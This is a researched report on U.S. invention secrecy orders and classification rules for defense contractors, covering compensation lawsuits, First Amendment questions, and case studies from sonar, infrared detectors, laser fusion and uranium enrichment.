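Inventors do better when the government has used the invention, because payment can then be calculated from deliveries. Farrand Optical, which made optical instruments for the armed services, applied in August 1946 for a patent on a gun sight called the "Hemisphere Sight", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Farrand Optical Co. v. United States* (1959). The Air Force obtained a secrecy order. It also wanted a second supplier, so at the government's request Farrand gave its engineering information to another manufacturer, which sold sights to the Air Force. Farrand sued in 1955 for payment on those sights. A law review note, *Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized*, puts the judgment at more than $650,000.

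Appeals judges reversed a ruling in Farrand's favor in 1962, the full court then split evenly, and both sides had appeals before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Farrand Optical Co. v. United States* (1963). Farrand may therefore have finally collected a different amount. Still, its claim rested on sights that a named company had made and the Air Force had bought, and neither Constant nor Linick had anything comparable.

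The largest settlements in the House committee's report also went to established companies for government use. International Telephone and Telegraph had a radar invention under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945. In 1961 the military departments paid it $1 million for past claims and agreed to license fees of up to another $2.9 million over 12 years. In 1977 General Electric received $400,000 for past use of another radar invention from the same period and $875,000 for a permanent license. The Army's lawyers told the committee that secrecy damages were often a small part of such settlements, which mostly paid for patent infringement. These sums are therefore a poor measure of what a lost commercial market would be worth.

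The Department of Energy had a separate Patent Compensation Board, and only two of the 40 applications it had considered by 1980 involved secrecy orders. The board rejected one, and the other ended in a $120,000 settlement. The inventor gave up all rights in that settlement, and the department did not say how much of the money was for secrecy.

The Federal Circuit held in Hornback's 2010 appeal that Section 183 stops covering government use when the patent issues. From then on, the owner must sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims under an older law. That law covers patented inventions used or made "by or for the United States", including those made by a government contractor.

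A company can still recover for the years before its patent was issued if it can connect the government's use to its patent application. Honeywell tried this with technology that made night-vision goggles usable in aircraft cockpits. According to Courthouse News, Allied Corp. filed the application in 1985, and a Navy engineer reviewed it the next year and recommended a secrecy order. The law firm Finnegan's summary, *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010), reports that the Federal Circuit let Honeywell bring the claim but sent the case back for further consideration of damages from before the patent.

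### The Damnjanovic settlement

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two private inventors from Michigan, received compensation for secrecy orders on their invention. They applied in July 2007 for a patent on a way to protect military and civilian aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The patent office imposed a secrecy order in January 2009 at the Air Force's request, and a second in November 2013. The Air Force denied their claim, and they sued in May 2014.

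In *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let a couple's compensation claim go ahead. They said they had lost sales and foreign patent rights and that the government had used their invention. At that stage they needed only a plausible account, not evidence. The judge dismissed their other claims, including that the Invention Secrecy Act was unconstitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that the government settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

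Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* calls the settlement a rare payment to private inventors and says it ended a lawsuit that might have fundamentally threatened the law. By December, though, only an appeal could have revived the constitutional claims. The couple also settled before they had to prove a lost sale, so the settlement is weak evidence that they could have.

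### Trying a case about a secret

In a lawsuit over a secret invention, the evidence may itself be secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence if revealing it would endanger national security. If the subject of the suit is itself a state secret, the court may have to dismiss the case. An inventor could therefore lose without any judge deciding whether the order was justified or how much it cost the inventor.

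The privilege does not bar every suit while a secrecy order is in force. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court considered an inventor's claim for compensation while his order was still in force. According to Nestor, the ruling lets a judge hold a closed trial if there is no serious risk of revealing military secrets. Courts can also seal documents and assign judges with clearances. Nestor expects the government to succeed in invoking the privilege when the inventor's case would require the government to disclose new classified information to the parties. A claim for government use is likely to require such disclosure, because the inventor has to show what the government built. Hornback agreed to set aside his government-use claim while his order lasted.

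Linick's case shows that a court can hold a trial despite secrecy orders. His three orders were still in force when the court heard witnesses and received the applications in evidence. The court first issued its opinion under seal, then published it a week later with two small deletions.

### Are secrecy orders unconstitutional?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. American courts are more suspicious of such orders than of punishment afterward. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, citing a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint.

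Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors are harder to defend than the restraint the Court rejected. The newspapers had documents the government had written and classified, whereas an inventor wants to describe his own idea. Courts allow prior restraints more readily in copyright and trade secret cases, but in those cases the speaker is usually repeating someone else's work.

The government can reply that the Court has always made exceptions for military danger. In 1931 the Court said that nobody would question the government's power to stop publication of troop transports' sailing dates. Working instructions for making a weapon are closer to a sailing date than to a history of a war, and they add little to political debate. H. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told the House committee in 1980 that the government could forbid private disclosures under a properly drafted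 criminal statute if the danger was great enough. The Act has criminal penalties and also offers compensation, which the newspapers would not have received.

This reply is convincing for some inventions, and Nestor concedes that the Act as a whole may be constitutional for that reason. But it does not justify every order, because no judge checks the official's opinion of how serious or likely the harm is. The government might also argue that inventors bring the orders on themselves by applying for patents when they could publish instead, but an inventor who abandons the application does not recover the right to speak. An inventor under a strict order for an invention that poses little danger would have the best case.

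No challenge to a secrecy order has been decided on the merits. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and the Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone for violating one. Foy declined to say whether the Act was constitutional. Nestor searched legal databases in 2025 and found two relevant First Amendment challenges. In one, the plaintiff could not identify any order against him. In the other, the Damnjanovics sought a declaration that the Act was invalid. They lost because the government had already lifted the orders, and the judge held that past injuries were not enough to justify a declaration.

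Suing before an order arrives is no easier, because an inventor can seldom show that one is imminent. An inventor named Farag wanted an order on his method of separating uranium isotopes and sued when the government refused. He later asked for $500 million. In 2007 the court called the danger from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" to support the suit. The court was deciding whether Farag had suffered an injury he could sue over. It was not reviewing the agencies' reasons for imposing orders on other people, so Nestor reads too much into the statement in thinking it casts doubt on all secrecy orders.

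The best time to sue is therefore while the order is in force. Hornback and Linick both did so, although only for money. Nestor thus seems too pessimistic in considering such a suit nearly impossible because of the state secrets privilege and the penalties for disclosure. An inventor could use the same sealed procedures to ask a court to lift an order. The larger obstacle may be that the government can end the case by lifting the order first. The government lifted the orders in all three Commerce Department appeals, as well as two on cryptographic inventions in 1978 after public protests. As a result, no court or Secretary ruled on those orders, although the agencies may simply have changed their minds.

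Nestor proposes letting inventors keep their right to sue after an order ends, and improving closed hearings for those still under one. The first change would matter more, because lifting an order would no longer end a First Amendment case.

### Contractors who agreed to secrecy

Most people under secrecy orders have a much weaker free speech claim. In fiscal 1979 the patent office issued 243 orders, and 200 of the applications were already marked classified when they arrived. A contractor that does classified work has usually agreed in advance to keep it secret.

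Courts enforce such promises. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government was entitled to the profits Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, made by publishing without the agency's review. He had agreed on joining the CIA to submit his writings for review. Foy testified that year that, without a statute, the government would need to show a grave danger to silence a stranger, but could sometimes enforce secrecy on a weaker showing against someone bound by an agreement or a special relationship. Snepp was an intelligence officer with a personal duty to his employer, so his case does not settle how far a company's promise extends to products it develops with its own money.

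A contractor is often in a better position to get paid than a private inventor. It can usually keep selling to the government under the order, it can ask for a price that allows for lost civilian business, and it has contracts and invoices to show what its invention is worth. It can also claim under section 183, but for commercial sales it needs the same proof as anyone else. Conductron's 1970 letter to the Air Force was a dated record of the market it was missing, but to recover for those sales, the company would probably still have had to name a customer who wanted its tiles and could not get them.

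## How does classification restrict what a contractor may sell?

A defense contractor may be unable to sell an invention because part of it is classified, even if the contractor owns the invention, has a buyer and faces no secrecy order. The contractor may not show classified information to a customer who lacks a clearance, or use it for a commercial purpose without the government's permission. How much of a product these restrictions affect depends on what officials have classified and on the terms of the contract.

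### Who can classify information?

Executive Order 13526, President Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), still sets the basic rules for classification. The White House began reviewing the system in June 2022, but the review had led to no new policy by the end of 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The federal rules for contractors still cited the order in July 2026.

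Officials can classify information only under four conditions. First, the official must have classification authority, which 1,661 people at 19 agencies held by delegation in fiscal 2024. Second, the information must fall into a listed category. One of these, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", could cover much advanced technology. Third, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Fourth, the government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government.

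The last condition matters most to companies. Work under a government contract is produced for the government, so officials can classify it even if the company keeps title. They have much less power over a product that a company develops with its own money. Under the contractor rules, such work can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company has already seen and the government has some ownership, control or other stake in it. The order therefore largely does not apply to a company that has never held a classified contract, but a company that has held one may need to show where its ideas came from.

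The President also barred officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it is "clearly related to the national security". They may not classify anything in order to restrain competition, but a decision they make for security reasons can stand even if it shuts out companies without clearances. Officials with significant doubt about the need for secrecy are supposed to leave information unclassified, but a company cannot enforce that instruction in court.

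An official who classifies something must set a date or event for its release. If no earlier date is possible, the usual limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Even ten years may be longer than the commercial life of an electronic product.

### The security terms of a contract

Companies that hold classified information must follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), codified at 32 CFR Part 117. Its *Classification* section requires the contracting agency to give the company a contract security classification specification that identifies the specific elements of the work that are classified. Defense agencies use DD Form 254 for this. The company may be allowed to help draft the specification, but the agency makes the final decision on its contents.

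A company's employees have to apply the specification to everything they write. An engineer who paraphrases classified information, or generates it "in new form", must mark the new document to match the source. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' data were so poor that the oversight office later stopped publishing these totals.

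Engineers can apply classification decisions correctly only if the guidance is clear, and it often isn't. The Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine classification guides in fiscal 2024, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, and found faults in eight. Two did not give a classification level for each element of information. Three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment. Nine guides are a small sample, and only DARPA's are likely to resemble those a weapons contractor uses. The office also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it inspected, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't mean the information should have been public.

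A company with a vague classification guide will probably err on the side of secrecy. It risks its clearance and its contracts if it discloses too much, while the agency loses nothing if the company gives up a civilian sale.

### Sales literature and leftover documents

eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* requires a contractor to get the agency's approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract, including in promotional sales literature and reports to stockholders. Unless the agency objects, the company may announce without review that it has won a contract, describe the subject in general terms and usually give the total price. It can't publish a data sheet for a related product without review if the data came from the classified contract.

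A contractor must still ask permission to publish information after it is declassified, and some of it may remain under the separate rules for sensitive unclassified material. Under the present rules, Conductron would have needed release approval for its radar-absorbing tiles even after the Air Force declassified them, as well as an end to the secrecy order.

The rules also limit how a company uses classified information internally. It must have a system to verify that it uses or keeps such information only for "a lawful and authorized" government purpose. A company would therefore seem to need permission to sell a sealed device even if no customer could discover its classified workings, because the difficulty of copying a product does not make its sale a government purpose. The reasoning behind the Navy's paint was that such a sale would reveal nothing; Captain Robillard thought nobody could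 copy the paint from a sample.

When a classified contract ends, the contractor must return the material the government supplied or was due to receive. It may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects. To keep them longer, it must give a reason. Accepted reasons include that the material is patentable or proprietary data to which the contractor has title, or that it will help the contractor's independent research. If the agency refuses, the contractor must destroy the classified material it received or generated, unless the agency wants it back or has declassified it. A contractor may therefore have to destroy its records of how its own invention works.

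### Who owns the invention?

Contractors usually keep title to what they invent. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let small businesses and nonprofits, including universities, keep title to inventions they make with federal money. Later presidents extended the policy to large companies. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026), the standard clause for a large company's research and development contract is still called "Ownership by the Contractor". The company must report each invention and state that it wants title, and the government receives a free license for its own purposes.

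The Act has no general exception for classified work, so the maker of a classified radar will often own the inventions in it. Several exceptions do touch on national security. An agency that conducts foreign intelligence or counterintelligence can restrict or remove the contractor's right to title when necessary to protect the security of those activities. Another exception covers government-owned Energy Department facilities that contractors run mainly for naval nuclear propulsion or weapons programs. An agency can also deny title to a contractor under a foreign government's control, or in "exceptional circumstances" if it decides that doing so would better serve the Act's aims.

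Classification may hurt a company's sales more than losing title to its invention does. Under the usual terms, a contractor that reports its invention properly keeps a nonexclusive license even when the government takes title. It can keep selling an unclassified product, though it cannot stop competitors from selling it too. A company with full title to a classified product, however, can sell it only to cleared customers with a government purpose.

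Contractors also have a right to apply for patents on classified work, a right the armed services could deny them under the 1950 purchasing rules. The standard clause, *Filing of Patent Applications-Classified Subject Matter* (2007), requires a contractor to send the agency any proposed application that discloses contract matter classified Secret or higher. The agency has 30 days to tell the contractor how to deliver the application to the patent office. If it doesn't, the contractor may file. For matter classified Confidential, the contractor must supply a copy before filing, but the clause sets no waiting period. Foreign applications on classified subject matter need written approval. The agency can still ask for a secrecy order.

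*Contract clause*, the companion instruction to contracting officers, calls for this language in every classified contract and in any other contract that might reasonably lead to a classified patent application. Contractors must include it in subcontracts for work that is likely to be classified. Agencies have been moving to a shorter set of purchasing rules, and defense contracting officers have used the new patent chapter since February 2026. The Department of Transportation's summary of the changes lists the security requirements for classified patent applications among the parts that remain, though the wording in new contracts may differ.

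A company needs more than patents, because much of a product's value lies in drawings, process data and software. DoD's rights in these depend partly on who paid for their development. If the government paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights and can let a competitor use the data for any purpose. If the company shared the cost, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which do not allow it to authorize commercial use. Officials are supposed to determine who paid at the lowest practicable level, so terms can differ between components. The government's license does not stop the company from using its own unclassified data commercially in either case.

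### Restricted Data

Nuclear information follows different rules. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who produces it. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy.

According to the eCFR manual, the Energy Department can classify a better way to produce special nuclear material as privately generated Restricted Data, even if a company developed it using only its own money and ideas. The classification has no ten-year or 25-year limit and lasts until the government decides to release the information.

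The government has enforced the category even against people with no contract. In 1979 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. According to the National Research Council, the article drew on publicly available sources, and the court lifted the injunction after a newspaper printed similar information. The case shows that the government can quickly block a private author from publishing, but may be unable to keep a secret that others can assemble from public material. No appeals court decided whether this use of the Act was constitutional.

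Congress went further for atomic weapons by barring patents on inventions useful only in them. The Atomic Energy Act also revoked existing patents on such inventions, with compensation. An inventor can apply to the Energy Department for an award instead. An invention with other uses can be patented, but the owner can't enforce the patent against use in atomic weapons. This bar is permanent, whereas a secrecy order only postpones a patent, at least in principle. The bar probably prevents few commercial sales, because an invention useful only in an atomic weapon has no lawful civilian market. The definition of Restricted Data is broader and matters more commercially, because it includes work on producing nuclear fuel, which has commercial customers.

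### A sensor for civilian customers

Suppose a company builds an infrared sensor for a classified surveillance aircraft and wants to sell a version that detects gas leaks at refineries. The company has to check each part of the sensor and the information in it, because some may be classified while the rest is not.

The lens and housing are the easiest parts to reuse. If the company designed them before the contract and already sells them, it can use them again. The aircraft program may have classified the fact that it uses that lens, but this would restrict only what the company says about the aircraft.

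The company invented the detector chip under the contract, kept title to it and made it by a process that the security specification does not list as classified. The company can probably build the chip into a civilian product for American customers. It will need the agency's approval to publish performance data from the contract, and a secrecy order on its patent application could impose further limits.

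Export controls may restrict foreign sales. The State Department's Munitions List covers items that are "inherently military in character", in the National Research Council's words, while the Commerce Department licenses many items with both civilian and military uses. The company may need a license even to share the chip's design with a foreign engineer in its American laboratory. The Munitions List includes some developmental sensors because the Defense Department paid for them, unless the contract identified them as intended for both civil and military use. A company that plans civilian uses therefore has good reason to say so before it signs the contract.

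Suppose next that the specification classifies the faintest signal the aircraft's sensor can detect. Anyone who tested a civilian sensor with the same chip might learn that figure, just as testing Conductron's tiles might have revealed how they absorbed radar. The company could ask the agency to declassify the figure, or it could design a less sensitive version. Redesigning the sensor is quicker, but it works only if the weaker version still finds gas leaks and a customer can't easily restore its full performance.

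The software that picks out a target from background heat may be the hardest part to reuse. If the method is classified, the company cannot put it in the civilian product, even in encrypted form. It could ask engineers who never worked on the program to write new software from public research. But the rule on privately developed work depends on what information "the contractor" had access to, without distinguishing between its teams. If the new software resembled the old, the company would want records showing how the second team developed it. If the company believed the new software might be classified, it would have to protect it and ask the agency for a decision. The executive order gives the agency 30 days to answer, which is a short time if officials have to compare two complex programs.

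Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that the separate facts do not. A brochure that lists the chip's wavelength, cooling method and weight might therefore be classified, even if the company could publish each detail alone.

### What engineers remember

The company can lock up drawings and search its servers for copied code, but it can't remove what its engineers have learned. An engineer who spent four years on the aircraft sensor knows which materials cracked when they were cooled, which suppliers were reliable and which promising designs wasted six months. Most of this is ordinary professional experience. Unless the specification or a classification guide covers it, the engineer can generally use it on the refinery sensor, which gives the company an advantage from the government's money without breaking any rule.

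Some of what the engineer knows will be classified, however, and it remains classified when someone restates it from memory. Cleared employees sign nondisclosure agreements that still bind them after they change jobs, but violations are hard to detect. Copying a classified algorithm may leave matching code, but an engineer who remembers from classified tests that an approach fails can leave it out of the civilian design without producing any such evidence. She may not know herself whether she is relying on a classified result or on general judgment.

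Trade secret law has a similar problem. Courts usually let employees take their general skill and knowledge to a new job but not their employer's particular secrets, and the boundary is often disputed. A former employer has a commercial reason to watch a competitor's products and sue, but a contracting agency may never look at a refinery sensor, and the engineer's company profits from her experience.

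A company can reduce the risk by keeping its classified and commercial teams apart. Separation is expensive, particularly for a small company with only two people who understand infrared detectors, and it loses much of the benefit of doing both kinds of work. The eCFR manual doesn't require it. The manual does require training at least every two years for employees who make derivative classification decisions, and those employees are expected to recognize classified information when they use it. They can do this fairly well when the information is a number or formula on a list, but they are much less able to recognize it in their own sense of what is likely to work.

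### Are the limits justified?

The case for these limits is strongest when a product would reveal what a military system can do. A foreign government could buy the refinery sensor through an ordinary company, test it and learn how to hide an aircraft from the military version. The contractor would collect the revenue and the armed forces would bear most of the loss, so the contractor is a poor judge of whether to take the risk. The contractor also agreed to the restrictions and could have charged the government more to make up for lost civilian sales.

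That argument is less convincing when the contractor could not have known what it was giving up. Guidance can change during a contract, and a company cannot have included the value of an unexpected invention in its price. A subcontractor may have had little say in the terms. Universities have also had disputes with the government over prepublication review. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences recommended limits on contract clauses that control scientific information. The National Research Council recounts that the Academy also warned that too much secrecy would weaken American technology enough to harm security. The Academy was concerned with scientific communication, so its warning applies less directly to a company that wants to sell a product.

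Contractors have a stronger complaint about information that has already leaked. Under the eCFR manual, they must keep protecting classified information that has appeared in the press until the agency tells them otherwise. A competitor without a contract can read the same article and use what it learns. The rule exists because a contractor that treated a leaked figure as public would confirm it. But if the leak is detailed enough to use without confirmation, the rule mostly puts the company that did the original work at a disadvantage.

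A contractor can challenge a classification it thinks is wrong. It must first raise the matter with the contracting agency, then submit a formal written challenge if the agency does not fix the problem. After 60 days without a written answer, it can ask for help from the agency that oversees its security, and after 120 days without a response, it can appeal to an interagency panel. It must protect the information in the meantime. The rules forbid retaliation, but the company must still tell an important customer that the customer made a mistake, and many companies may prefer to drop a small civilian product. Harper proposes financial awards for agency employees who bring successful challenges in good faith. This might correct some errors, but those employees would have no reason to look for the ones that block a contractor's civilian sales.

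## What happened when firms tried to sell technology from classified fields?

Companies have brought some classified technology to market, but largely on the government's terms. In four cases outside cryptography, they waited anywhere from a few months to decades. General Instrument sold a weaker version of a secret Navy sonar, and Honeywell licensed its infrared detectors after the government declassified them. KMS Industries quickly got permission to pursue laser fusion but never built a reactor. Uranium enrichment technology stayed secret even when a private company had invented it.

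### Sea Beam, a weaker sonar for civilian ships

In 1960 engineers at General Instrument, an American electronics company, were designing a radar to map the Soviet Union from a U-2 spy plane. The Soviets shot down a U-2 that May, and the Air Force dropped the project. According to Hydro International's *A Note on Fifty Years of Multi-beam*, General Instrument's sonar group then proposed using the same principle to map the seabed. The Navy paid for the work and in 1963 installed the first Sonar Array Sounding System (SASS) on a test ship. Ordinary echo sounders sent down a single wide beam, but SASS eventually had 61 beams, each one degree wide, and drew a contour map of a strip of seabed as the ship moved.

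General Instrument wanted civilian customers to keep its sonar business going after it had equipped the Navy's ships. But the Navy classified the data and forbade the company to discuss the concept with other countries, as Eugene Weisberger, a general manager there, recalls in *The Invention of SASS*. The company's first civilian model, presented at a conference in 1971, had beams five degrees wide, worked only in 150 to 600 meters of water, and attracted little interest.

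General Instrument had already put a better product, a 16-beam sounder, on three ships of the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, but the crews recorded only the center beam. In 1974 the Navy released some SASS data for a French and American study of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, and civilian scientists began asking for the equipment. The company argued that if it could not sell abroad, other countries would eventually develop the technology themselves. The Navy relented and let it sell the 16-beam system, with all its beams in use, under the name Sea Beam. Weisberger says the government limited foreign sales to friendly countries and required much lower performance than that of the Navy's system.

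Sea Beam's beams were 2⅔ degrees wide. In water 4,000 meters deep, each covered a patch of seabed about 190 meters across directly under the ship, compared with about 70 meters for a one-degree beam, so the civilian version blurred or missed features that the Navy could map. It was still much sharper than the single-beam sounders oceanographers had been using. In the 1980s, surveys with Sea Beam and similar systems found cratered undersea volcanoes and mapped canyons in detail.

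The first Sea Beam entered service on the French research ship *Jean Charcot* in 1977, 14 years after the Navy's first system. Weisberger puts the delivery in 1974, but NOAA Fisheries' *SeaBeam Classic* also dates the product to 1977. Weisberger may have confused the delivery with the release of the Navy's data. Secrecy probably explains only part of the delay. The computer on the first Navy system was unreliable, and a civilian version became much more practical as computers improved.

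General Instrument does not seem to have lost its lead by waiting. It held the patent and had no competitor when the French came to buy. Their negotiator told Weisberger privately that they would have preferred to buy "anywhere in the world other than the United States". By the end of the 1980s, seven countries had nearly 40 multibeam systems, including Norwegian, Japanese, German and Soviet models. Weisberger's warning to the Navy about foreign development was correct, though he had an obvious interest in making it. Another decade of the ban would probably have let foreign competitors take the market.

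### Honeywell's infrared detectors

In the late 1970s, Honeywell, an American electronics company, began developing a new kind of infrared detector with the Department of Defense. Existing infrared cameras relied on exotic materials and cryogenic cooling, so they were expensive and sold in small numbers. Honeywell's detector, the microbolometer, needs no cooling. It is an array of tiny elements that warm slightly when infrared light hits them, which changes their electrical resistance. The camera converts those changes into a picture.

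Honeywell's microbolometer, an infrared detector, remained classified under a defense contract until 1992, according to KnowMade's *Honeywell Microbolometer Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2015). Only two of Honeywell's patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) appeared before then, so other companies would have had little way to know about the technology. Laser Focus World's *Uncooled infrared arrays sense image scenes* dates the detector's development to the early 1990s, more than a decade after the work began.

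Once it was free to do so, Honeywell licensed its patents to several companies. Flight International reported that Rockwell's license included a transfer of the technology for production. Boeing North American also took a license and was for a time the only company selling the detectors on the open market. The Defense Department had kept the technology secret, but its research agency, ARPA, later sponsored a team that included Honeywell, Rockwell and the camera maker Inframetrics, according to Laser Focus World's *ARPA-sponsored team to develop uncooled focal-plane-array silicon detectors*. The team won $9.2 million in federal money to develop, manufacture and sell the detectors to industrial and military customers.

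KnowMade reports that Honeywell signed a second round of licenses in the early 2000s and that by 2015 its design was the most widely used type of uncooled detector. Secrecy had lasted well over ten years, but Honeywell probably lost much less than ten years of sales because it was still developing the detector for part of that time. Its late-issued patents also ran further into the commercial period, as they did for companies under wartime secrecy orders. Industrial customers who went without cheaper cameras probably lost more, as did engineers elsewhere who could have built on the work.

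### KMS and laser fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, learned how hydrogen bombs work while consulting for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the country's nuclear programs, sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. It later gave him a grant to study whether lasers could produce fusion. Other researchers had published work on heating the fuel with a laser, but Brueckner calculated that the laser would also crush a small sphere of fuel, making it produce far more neutrons.

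In Wellerstein's (2008) *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, the physicist described what followed. Brueckner took the idea to KMS Industries, a company he already advised, which hoped to build small fusion reactors. In 1969 AEC security officials told him his work was classified and he must stop. He and the head of KMS, Keeve Siegel, took the matter to the commission, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let the company proceed. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the commission had been strict but fair. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that letters from the time suggest a less friendly relationship.

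KMS set up a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with about 40 scientists and paid for it partly with money from Burmah Oil. It still had to keep details of its work secret. Brueckner's papers suggest that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen and could not have worked on military lasers, although he did not remember those conditions. In 1972 scientists at Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, published a paper on laser compression. Brueckner was upset because it contained things he had been unable to say in his own papers. KMS was competing with laboratories that had more money and a better chance of getting their results declassified.

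KMS announced in May 1974 that it had detected neutrons from fusion, as reported in Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). But it was still far from a working reactor. Its early calculations had suggested that about a thousand joules of laser energy could ignite a fuel pellet, but ignition turned out to take about a thousand times more. Brueckner left in 1974, and Siegel died in 1975 while testifying before Congress.

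The government became the company's customer. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that KMS had met the terms of its 1976 and 1977 laser fusion contracts and made several unique contributions to the manufacture of fuel targets. Brueckner's patent on fuel pellets, filed in July 1970, was not issued until October 1981. He said he never made any money from his fusion patents, which belonged to KMS.

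Technical problems with the physics hurt KMS far more than secrecy did, so the case offers little evidence of how secrecy affects a company with a working product. But it does show how hard it can be to separate a private idea from secret knowledge. James Tuck, a Los Alamos scientist, accused Brueckner of stealing the idea of laser fusion. Brueckner said he had not known of any earlier classified work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had in some way influenced his designs. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, maintained that his laboratory had studied the approach in about 1960.

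His patent applications also led to the declassification of Livermore's earliest work on laser fusion, Wellerstein told Inverse.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and the power reactors of the 1970s needed fuel with 2% to 4%. Raising this share is called enrichment, and enriching uranium much further produces material for a bomb. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier molecules move toward the wall.

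In 1958 the AEC hired Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, to reproduce his machine at the University of Virginia. The machine was 13 inches long and used less than 10 watts, according to *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003). Abajian and Fishman wrote in *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973) that Zippe's report was the last unclassified publication on centrifuge technology in the United States.

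The AEC had a good reason for secrecy. In a 1960 study included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the contractor Union Carbide concluded that building a small secret plant would "not be too difficult". It estimated that even a country with little industry could produce weapons material in about eight years with help from a more advanced country.

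Until 1971 the AEC also kept private companies out of enrichment technology, except as its contractors. It changed this policy because power stations would soon need more fuel than its three plants could supply. It gave seven companies, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, access to classified information and permission to do their own research. It hoped they would build the next plants, but by August 1973 none had offered to.

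Vincent Abajian, who wrote the 1973 article with Fishman, was chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, one of the seven companies. They complained that the AEC had still not declassified detailed cost figures, which slowed planning and made it harder to raise money. But they also described obstacles that would have remained without secrecy. A plant using the older method, gaseous diffusion, would cost about $1 billion and need another $700 million for electric power. A company would also need a license, face an antitrust review and possibly compete with the government's own plants.

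In 1977 President Carter chose to build a government centrifuge plant in Ohio. The government abandoned it in 1985, when the world had too much enrichment capacity and a laser process looked more promising. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) began reviving the technology in 1999, 28 years after the Atomic Energy Commission first invited private companies in. *The American Centrifuge*, from USEC's successor Centrus, describes a machine that the Energy Department originally developed in the 1980s.

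European companies made faster progress. Zippe had returned to Germany and, according to Time's *Atoms at Retail*, joined Degussa, which was making experimental centrifuges. The German and Dutch programs were commercial and unclassified, and an AEC official warned in 1960 that American secrecy would achieve little if they stayed unclassified. The United States urged its allies to impose secrecy too. AEC chairman John McCone knew this might fail but thought it "worth trying", according to the National Security Archive.

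The Europeans eventually kept their advances secret, but they continued to develop them for sale. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their research and work toward commercial plants. The plants succeeded commercially, but in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from the Dutch plant for Pakistan, whose technology later reached Iran and North Korea. The theft showed that the AEC had been right about the danger but could not remove it by restricting American companies.

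The American program did produce one successful spinoff. Norman Anderson, a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked with Union Carbide's centrifuge group and the drug company Eli Lilly on a machine to purify influenza vaccine. Earlier vaccine was more than 98% egg debris and could cause dangerous allergic reactions. Electro-Nucleonics, which was struggling to enter the enrichment business, received the right to build and sell the machine. The machine separated virus from liquid and was presumably much less of a security concern than one that enriched uranium.

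SILEX, a laser enrichment process, was invented privately and classified later. The Australian company Silex Systems began developing it in 1992, and USEC bought the right to develop it further in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that it had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. The owners did not object, and an official told Secrecy News (2001) that the decision had been "non-adversarial". They had a reason to cooperate, because the United States and Australia had signed an agreement the year before to help bring the technology to the American market.

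USEC stopped supporting SILEX in 2002, but Silex Systems later licensed it to General Electric, which formed a partnership with Hitachi, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser uranium enrichment returns from the dead*. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina despite objections from arms control groups. In April 2016, General Electric and Hitachi said they wanted to leave the project because of changed priorities and difficult market conditions, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

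In October 2025 the process reached technology readiness level 6, roughly a working pilot system, according to Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. That was 24 years after the process was classified, and it was not yet operating commercially. Secrecy may have made it harder to find partners and staff, but the weak market for nuclear fuel seems to have been a bigger obstacle.

### How the technology got out

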